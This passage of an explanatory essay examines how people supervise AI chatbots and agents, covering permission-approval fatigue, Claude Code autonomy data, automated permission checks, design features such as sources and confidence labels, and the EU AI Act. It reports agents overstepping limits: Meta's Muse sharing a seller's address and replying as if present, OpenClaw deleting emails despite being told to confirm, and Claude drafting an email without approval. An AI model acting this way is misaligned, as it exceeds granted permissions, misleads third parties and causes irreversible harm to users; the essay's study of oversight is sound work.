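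A parent who approves each item in a forty-item order, at ten seconds per request, spends nearly seven minutes, perhaps as long as ordering by hand. The cereal might be the thirty-first request. Watching and interrupting takes fewer clicks, but the parent has to be looking at the screen when the agent makes the swap. Reviewing the result means reading the finished basket, where an unfamiliar cereal stands out among the usual items. If the parent leaves the review until after delivery, someone has to read the box before anyone eats the cereal.

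The fourth way is standing permission, a rule the parent sets once, such as "buy the usual items, up to £100". It takes no time each week, but it only covers problems the parent foresaw. A ban on replacements would stop the agent from buying the almond cereal, but a spending limit would not. Families can also combine methods, such as by setting a rule for the usual items and checking the basket before the agent pays.

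### How users of a coding agent change with experience

The best records of how people supervise agents come from programmers. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compared people who had used it for different numbers of sessions. At the time, users had to approve each action by default, but they could turn on automatic approval.

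People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run entirely on automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, and half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise the agent. New users approve each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong, which may be a better use of their attention than approving every file edit.

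The same figures fit a less reassuring explanation, in which people supervise less and then have more to correct. Suppose, as an extreme case, that people interrupt only in sessions with automatic approval, and that all sessions are equally long. New users would then interrupt about a quarter of the turns in those sessions (5 ÷ 20), and experienced users slightly less than a quarter (9 ÷ 40). The overall interruption rate would have nearly doubled even though no one was watching automatically approved turns more closely.

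The reasons for interrupting don't show which of the two accounts is right either. In 32% of cases, users were supplying missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others stopped it because they already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. To decide between the accounts, researchers would need to know how many mistakes nobody stopped, which a count of interruptions leaves out.

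Experience may not be the cause. Users who stayed may have differed from the start, as in the comparison of new and long-standing chatbot users. The study followed accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by its publication had averaged about five a day. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that some may have changed a default setting they never liked.

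The agent also stopped on its own to ask questions, and on complex tasks it did so more often than people interrupted it. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and less often to clarify a vague request (13%) or get approval (11%). Such pauses could help the family with the cereal, but only if the agent treats the swap as doubtful. Anthropic cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop at the right moments.

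All the evidence on experience comes from one company's coding tool, between late 2025 and early 2026, and Claude did the classifying. Software is also unusually easy to supervise, because a programmer can run the code and restore an earlier version before anyone else sees it. In a separate sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on Claude, about half of them in software engineering, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Sending an email to a customer counted as irreversible, and an agent that manages someone's inbox may do that many times a day.

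### Approving without reading

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests. That figure alone is weak evidence of carelessness. If one request in a thousand were dangerous, a user who read every request and refused only the dangerous ones would still approve 99.9%.

Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment, and partway through each session it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, a decline that resembles automation complacency. But testers missed about five in six of the dangerous commands even at the start, so fatigue during the session explains only a small part of the problem.

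The testers had less to lose than people working on their own files, and Anthropic was making a case for a new product setting. This setting, "auto mode", replaces most approval requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most personal plans in August 2026, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. If people now approve fewer actions by hand, that may reflect the company's choice of default as much as users' habits.

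Users rejected 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its permission requests. Plans may be wrong more often, but they also concern decisions that users tend to keep for themselves. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) estimated that users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and only 20% of those about how to do it. A request to run a particular command concerns how to do the work, which users had mostly left to the agent.

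Users' accounts suggest more care than the testers' results do. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after the requests kept looking alike.

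This is the kind of change the argument's second premise describes, although the evidence relies on memory and comes from people using agents at work. Some of the change may have little to do with trust. Salerno and colleagues point out that people also approve requests because they are tired or have a deadline. Another interviewee became more cautious after reading horror stories about agents.

Most practitioners supervised the agent in more than one way. About 69% said they interrupted or redirected it when necessary, 52% checked the finished work, and half set limits in advance. But 40% sometimes let it run with little monitoring, and one said he just hoped "it does the right thing".

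Even an attentive user may not be able to judge an agent's request for approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming people's files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the request showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. Similarly, a parent asked by a grocery agent to "confirm item 31" wouldn't know what they were approving.

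### When people outside software supervise an agent

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 US residents who did not work in software to supervise a simulated assistant through a scripted day of email, calendar and travel tasks. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary for the tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

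The first group approved or refused every action. For the second group, an automated reviewer approved some actions and referred the rest to the user. The third group set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

| | Approve every action | Automated review first | Standing rules |
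|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Requests for unrequested actions that people approved | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |

Standing rules gave the weakest protection because people rarely used them to allow or forbid actions in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and when the assistant asked, they usually agreed. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, only 15 did so automatically under an "allow" rule. The 67% partly reflects who was asked, since anyone who had chosen "never" for private information saw no request to read it. But the 40% in the bottom row includes those blocked actions and is still the lowest of the three.

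People in all three groups reported feeling in control. A parent's feeling of being in charge of a grocery agent may therefore be weak evidence of what the agent is buying.

Yan did not measure whether people read the requests, and agreeing to an unrequested action is not always a mistake. Nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, and some travellers might welcome $12 insurance they had forgotten to ask for. The money and messages were imaginary, and the average session took 11 minutes. Some of the people who set standing rules were recruited later, so the groups were not fully randomized and may have differed in other ways.

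How much control people have at home also depends on the product. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents in May and June. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode required approval for every action covered by a permission. They found no way to approve or refuse actions in its agent mode, which operates a remote browser and opened Gmail freely. Claude's chatbot once created an email draft without asking, even though it was set to "Needs approval". Someone used to one agent asking for approval may wrongly assume that another will ask too.

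### Two agents that did more than their users expected

In September 2026 Meta released Muse, a personal agent that can keep working for long periods. According to Gear Live (2026), Meta said Muse asks the user before sensitive actions such as sending mail or buying something, records what it does, and lets users set how much access it has to each app.

Within days, Meta's AI agent Muse had given a stranger the home address of Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto who was selling a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), relaying the Guardian's reporting, describes how Muse agreed a price with the buyer, who travelled to the building with his wife and daughter and messaged to say he had arrived. Muse replied "yep I'm here!", but Robb was out and knew nothing about the sale. The buyer left after 20 minutes.

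Robb had entered his address as the pickup location but said he never gave Muse permission to share it. According to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026), he said that a standing setting for Marketplace messages let Muse arrange the pickup, and that he had expected to be asked again before anyone visited. He may have thought he was delegating replies such as "yes, it's still available", but the setting also covered a reply containing his address. Taking the keyboard off sale afterwards would not undo that disclosure.

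The other user was Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment and safety at Meta. In February she told OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to confirm with her before acting on her email. It began deleting messages anyway, and she "couldn't stop it" from her phone, so she had to run to the computer (Krebs on Security, 2026). The agent deleted hundreds of emails, according to the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026).

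Yue first tried the agent on a small test inbox, where it did well enough to earn her trust, according to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*. She thought the size of her real inbox had triggered compaction, in which the software condenses earlier material to make room for more. Compaction can lose an instruction given in conversation, whereas software outside the model can enforce a permission setting however long the conversation gets. Her plan to watch the agent and interrupt it also depended on a working stop command.

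Neither case shows that routine weakened anyone's supervision. Muse had just come out, and both users knew far more about technology than most people. Anecdotes like these show how supervision can fail, but not how often it does among the millions who have downloaded such agents.

### Whether habits carry over from answers to actions

So far, many people who consult chatbots every day are reluctant to let them shop as well, so the habit does not seem to carry over easily. Sandle (2026), in *AI shopping agents are reaching retailers*, reported that Black Friday figures suggested consumers were much more willing to let AI find products and compare prices than to let it complete a purchase. Hanford-Ostmann and Liebergen (2026), in *AI shopping assistants growing in popularity, but consumer trust still lags*, found that most people who use AI shopping assistants still verify the recommendations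 before buying, especially for expensive or health-related products. Even among the practitioners Salerno and colleagues surveyed, who already used agents, 58.9% said they would never grant one access to email or other personal information.

However, people's reluctance to start delegating is poor evidence of how they behave once they have started. A family might hesitate for a year before giving an agent access to their grocery account, then stop checking the basket within a month.

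Another reason for doubt is that habits depend on cues, and the cues here are different. Nobody reminds a parent who has stopped reading the leaflet to read it, but a parent supervising an agent may get a request with a button to press. That request looks more like a cookie notice than a question about fever. Careless approval of an agent's actions may therefore come more from years of clicking "accept" than from a year of asking a chatbot about dinner.

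Trust could carry over more easily than habit. Yue's trust carried over from a test inbox to a real one, and people who thought highly of one AI companion tended to think highly of another. But each example involves only one kind of use. None of these studies compared how people check a chatbot's answers with how the same people supervise an agent, so the fifth premise is still an assumption.

People may learn to approve an agent's actions without reading them simply by using the agent, regardless of how they used chatbots before. The testers approved dangerous commands during a single session, and a third of the practitioners said they had grown less careful with agents' permission requests. This evidence comes mostly from programmers, and families may behave differently when their own money or front door is involved.

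The randomised trial of a year's chatbot use could test the fifth premise as well as settle the second. At the end, the researchers would give both groups the same unfamiliar shopping agent and have it propose a few harmless purchases that nobody had asked for. If the group that had used a chatbot for a year approved more of these purchases, an effect of that use would have carried over to how they supervised the agent.

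## Ways to support oversight in ordinary use

Companies and families can try to make checking easier without waiting for that trial. A company can change what appears beside an answer, a family can agree on rules, and a legislature can place duties on the company. Large experiments on what appears beside an answer have had mixed results, and some features that users ask for made people more likely to accept wrong answers.

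### What users asked for

Pyae drew four design proposals from the survey of frequent chatbot users. Chatbots should show sources next to facts and numbers. They should show how they reached an answer and how uncertain it is. They should retain corrections so that users don't have to correct the same mistake twice. Users should be able to inspect, change and undo whatever a chatbot stores about their preferences.

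The proposals come from respondents' requests, and Pyae did not test them. Pyae asked what would make people more confident in an answer without double-checking it. Sources were the most common request among the 77 who replied, though one respondent wrote, "Nothing. This is an inherently probabilistic tool." Because the question asked about confidence, a feature can satisfy these requests by reassuring people, even if they find no more errors than before.

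### Sources beside an answer

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested the effects of sources and explanations on 308 US adults. Each person answered eight difficult questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, with help from an AI that was wrong on half of them. Its replies came with links to sources, an explanation, both or neither.

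| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Time spent when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 53 seconds |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 63 seconds |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 83 seconds |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 86 seconds |

The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so without links or explanations, the wrong answers seemed more plausible than the right ones. People accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones when the answers came with links, and more of both when they came with explanations.

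An explanation can still give a careful reader something to check. One reply answered yes to the Brazil question but put the country's population at 213 million of the continent's 430 million, or about half. People agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself like this, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent.

Even with links alone, people accepted about two-thirds of the wrong answers and spent half a minute longer on each. Most participants, 189 of the 308, never opened a link, and an unopened link can give people false confidence. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed AI search results to 4,927 US adults and found that reference links raised trust just as much when they were broken or invented. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) found that adding randomly chosen citations to some of ChatGPT's answers also raised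 trust, although people who checked the citations trusted the answers less.

Designers could therefore put the evidence where people will read it. In Warren, Eser and colleagues' *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), people interviewed about possible designs preferred sources with a quotation because these took less effort to check. If an assistant quoted the part of a paracetamol leaflet that lists both strengths of syrup, a parent might look at the bottle, which a bare link would not prompt them to do. The company would have to make sure the quotation was real.

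### Expressed uncertainty and warnings

A chatbot can also show a confidence level with an answer. Warren and colleagues tested this on 5,151 US adults who used AI at least monthly. Each saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the starting dose of a blood pressure drug. Half the versions gave a wrong answer, and the wrong dose was five times the right one. Some answers had a label or percentage showing high or low confidence, which the researchers assigned regardless of whether the answer was right.

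The labels had little effect. On a five-point scale of accuracy, people gave an average rating of 3.77 to answers marked high-confidence and 3.62 to those marked low-confidence. The study measured impressions, so it can't show whether anyone would have checked the dose.

The eight people interviewed also disagreed about what confidence meant. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate. One thought high confidence meant that the chatbot had checked the answer: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that."

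More detailed displays of uncertainty can reduce checking. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions, with AI answers that were wrong half the time. People who saw words shaded according to the probability the model had assigned them agreed with the AI 73.0% of the time, compared with 67.4% for people who saw no uncertainty information. Another group saw a diagram of the reasoning, with the model's own uncertainty score for each step. This group searched the web less, and their odds of opening a link were less than half those of people without the diagram.

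Neither display made people's final answers more accurate. The group with the diagram may have felt they had already examined the answer. But the scores came from the same model as the answer, so the group had replaced some of their verification with scrutiny of the model's own output.

Many chatbots also show a standing warning such as "AI can make mistakes". *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared a general warning like this with a series of cards describing specific risks. Each card appeared for five seconds before people could rate its importance. Among 500 participants, the cards lowered trust in chatbots for health information by a little under half a standard deviation, and cards about health risks lowered it further.

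Overall, the cards did not make people more confident about when to rely on a chatbot. Compared with similar people who saw only the general warning, those who knew more about AI reported more confidence after reading the cards, and those less inclined to think analytically reported less. A fuller warning may therefore be most helpful to people who already know more about AI and need it least. Zhou and colleagues did not measure whether people checked more afterward.

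Lower trust can also lead people to reject good answers. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier study in which highlighting uncertain passages reduced overreliance but made people reject more correct answers. Suppose a display leads people to reject an extra 20 of every 100 wrong answers and an extra 5 of every 100 right ones. When half the answers are wrong, as in most of these experiments, the display prevents four mistakes for each good answer lost. When 1% are wrong, 10,000 answers include 100 wrong and 9,900 right, so people avoid 20 mistakes but lose 495 good answers. The display could still be worthwhile for questions about medicine if rejecting an answer only means reading the label.

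### Prompts that make people think first

Designers can also add a step that makes users think before they accept an answer. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function. The idea came from medicine and aviation, where checklists serve a similar purpose. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that forcing functions reduced overreliance on an AI more than explanations did, but people disliked the versions that worked best.

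Newer evidence is less encouraging. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Before judging each draft, some people answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, some considered what would happen if one step changed, some did both exercises, and some did neither.

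People who looked for assumptions accepted faulty drafts less often than those who did the "what if" exercise, but not significantly less often than those who had no exercise. An analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks linked the assumptions exercise to less accurate feedback than no exercise. Participants rated the two exercises together as the most helpful, although they were not the most effective. A company that chose between such features by user preference could easily pick the wrong one.

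A more specific prompt might work better in the fever example. Before stating a dose, the chatbot could ask what strength is printed on the bottle. A parent can answer "are you sure?" without checking the bottle, but to answer this question they have to read the label or rely on memory. The prompt takes a few seconds and appears only when a wrong assumption could do harm. None of these experiments tested such a prompt.

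Prompts before every answer would probably lose their effect. The coding testers who approved dangerous commands refused fewer of them as the number of requests grew. The experiments on sources and uncertainty took only about six minutes (Warren and colleagues), 15 minutes (Kim and colleagues) and 24 minutes (Villavicencio and colleagues), so even a feature that did well in one of them might become as easy to ignore as a cookie notice with repeated use.

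### Corrections that last

Pyae's proposal about corrections is attractive because users would have to catch each mistake only once. A parent could tell the chatbot that the syrup at home is 250 mg per 5 ml, and it would use that figure the next time a child had a fever.

But a stored correction can go out of date. If the family then buys the weaker syrup, the same note would lead the parent to give about half the intended dose. The chatbot could reduce this risk by showing the note and its date and asking whether it still applies. Users' corrections can also be wrong from the start, like those of the student who told ChatGPT which multiple-choice answer to give. One of Pyae's respondents saw "a risk of misinformation if chatbot learns directly from users".

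This is why users also need to be able to inspect and undo what the chatbot stores. But doing so is another chore, and the students who never asked what ChatGPT kept might not have done it.

Pyae hopes that lasting corrections would also make people feel more in control, since 78% of respondents were satisfied with their chatbot but only 45% felt in control of it. Because that feeling would be a poor test of whether the feature improves oversight, it would be better to count how often a corrected mistake returns and how often an old correction causes a new mistake.

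### Rules at home

Families already set rules for televisions and telephones, and they can do the same for chatbots. The grandmother's rule about reading the medicine box has an advantage over most of the features above, because people can follow it without doubting the chatbot. Picking up the box reminds them to read it, so the rule works even when a wrong answer looks right.

Many people already make the distinctions that such rules need. Warren and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 US adults who used AI at least monthly, and asked when it would be important to know that a chatbot was unsure. 79% said it was important for health, 77% for legal matters, 72% for financial matters, 59% for everyday needs such as recipes, and 42% for games and entertainment. Only 38.9% named high stakes as something that prompted them to double-check. The two questions are not directly comparable, but the gap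 suggests that some people who care about errors in health advice do not habitually check for them.

A family could agree that nobody sends a letter to a court or landlord until a second person has read it. It could let a ten-year-old ask the chatbot about fractions but require the child to take questions about pain to an adult. One named parent could approve each payment by a shopping agent. Naming the person matters because the students who checked less in team projects may each have assumed that someone else would check.

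These rules take little time per use, but the work may fall mostly on one parent. Rules about what people ask are hard to enforce, since a teenager can consult a chatbot on a phone in bed. A rule about what people do after getting an answer, such as not taking pills without telling an adult, is easier to monitor. Someone who lives alone has nobody at home to check an answer and may need to ask a pharmacist, an advice service or a friend.

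The case for household rules rests on reasoning and what people say they care about, which is weaker evidence than a trial. A researcher could test the rules by asking some families to adopt one about medicine, then comparing how often they and other families read the label six months later.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, is unusual in naming overreliance as a danger. Article 14 concerns high-risk systems. Some are products, or safety components of products, that already come under certain EU safety laws. The others are for use in eight sensitive areas listed in Annex III, such as education, asylum and criminal justice.

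Suppose a university uses an AI system to rank applicants. Under Article 14, the company that provides the system must design it so that an admissions officer can oversee it effectively, which includes understanding its limits, disregarding its ranking and stopping it. The company must also enable the officer to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency to automatically rely or over-rely on a system's output. The university is the deployer because it uses the system under its own authority, and Article 26 requires it to assign oversight to someone with the necessary competence.

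Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They doubt that awareness is enough, because automation bias also depends on a system's design and on working conditions that the provider does not control, such as how the organisation arranges the job. The bias would also be hard to prove in court, because many decisions have no known right answer to compare with the officer's. Zhou and colleagues' experiment gives some support to their doubt about awareness, since telling people about the risks lowered their trust but did not make them surer about when to rely on a chatbot.

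These duties do not apply yet. The Council of the EU gave final approval to an amendment to the Act in June 2026, as reported in EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the amendment postponed the duties for Annex III systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and set an August 2028 deadline for other high-risk systems. It did not change the content of the oversight duties for the Annex III areas. Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the delay only bought time.

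Even when the duties apply, they will seldom cover a parent using a chatbot. The definition of deployer excludes anyone using a system "in the course of a personal non-professional activity". This spares families from legal duties at home, but it also means that no organisation has to train the parent or give them time to check the chatbot's answers. Providers still have duties when the user is at home, but Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, and a general chatbot that someone asks about a fever will not usually be one. An app sold specifically to calculate medicine doses might be, if it counts as a medical device.

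For ordinary chatbots, the Act mainly requires transparency. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. A parent who opens a chatbot already knows that. The Act largely lets the company decide whether the chatbot quotes a leaflet, asks about the bottle or shows only a general warning, although other laws, such as consumer protection law, still apply.

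### Who should do the checking?

One view is that people can learn to supervise assistants well, as they learned to judge websites and salesmen. Anthropic takes this view in its AI Fluency Index. It advises people to treat a first answer as a starting point, question work that looks finished, and tell the chatbot how to behave, for example by asking it to say what it is uncertain about. Users gave such instructions in only 30% of the conversations Anthropic studied.

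It makes sense to involve users because they know things the company doesn't, such as which bottle is in the cupboard and whether a message to a girlfriend sounds like them. Some learn where to check, like the traveller who started using other services for hotel prices. If companies tried to remove every risk themselves, they might make chatbots refuse to answer useful questions.

But Anthropic's figures are only correlations, so they do not show that its advice works. Much of the advice also leads users to talk more with the chatbot, which is not the same as looking at a label. Anthropic sells a chatbot, so it benefits if people see catching errors as a skill users should learn.

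The opposing view is that a product's safety should not depend on a tired person checking it. Research on automation supports this, since practice alone did not stop experts from becoming complacent. So does Anthropic's test of its coding agent, in which an automated check stopped far more of the dangerous commands than paid testers did. Improvements a company makes to its product also reach people who lack confidence, spare time and someone to ask.

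Shifting more of the checking to companies may make users worse at catching the errors that remain, because they will see fewer of them. A company therefore shouldn't rely on users to catch what its own checks miss. If it cites user checking as evidence that a chatbot is safe, it should measure how many errors ordinary users catch after months of use.

It makes sense to give each check to whoever has the information to make it. A family would have to ask thousands of medical questions to learn how often a chatbot gets doses wrong, whereas a company can run that test before release and publish the result. The company can also make the chatbot ask about the syrup's strength, but the parent still has to read it off the bottle, which takes less than a minute.
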